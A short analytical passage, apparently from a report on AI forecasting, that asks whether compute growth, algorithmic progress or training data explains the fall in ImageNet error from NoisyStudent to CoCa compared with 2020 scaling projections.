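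The 2020 ImageNet projections are harder to judge, because compute, algorithms and data all changed together. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew 2.8-fold from NoisyStudent to CoCa. The fall in error between those two models would have taken a 29-fold increase under the 2020 power law and about a 610-fold increase under the reciprocal-log curve. Something other than compute must therefore have had the same effect as a further 10-fold increase in compute if the power law had the right shape, or about a 220-fold increase if the reciprocal-log curve did.

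Better algorithms could account for the factor of 10. Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate, that the compute needed halves every nine months, gives that factor over the two and a half years between the models. The year term in the 2020 study gives a similar answer. Thompson and colleagues estimated that log error fell by 0.04 a year at constant compute per pass, which over two and a half years would lower an error of 11.5% to 9.1% without any more compute. They left this term out of their projections, but with it the power law would have come close to the 2022 record.

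But the same evidence can nearly account for the reciprocal-log curve's error. At the fast end of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval, where the compute needed halves every four months, better algorithms would account for a factor of 180, close to the missing 220. Differences in training data further complicate the comparison, since Yu and colleagues trained CoCa on three billion labelled images as well as text and pictures from the web. To separate the causes, someone would have to train NoisyStudent's recipe with CoCa's compute, and vice versa.
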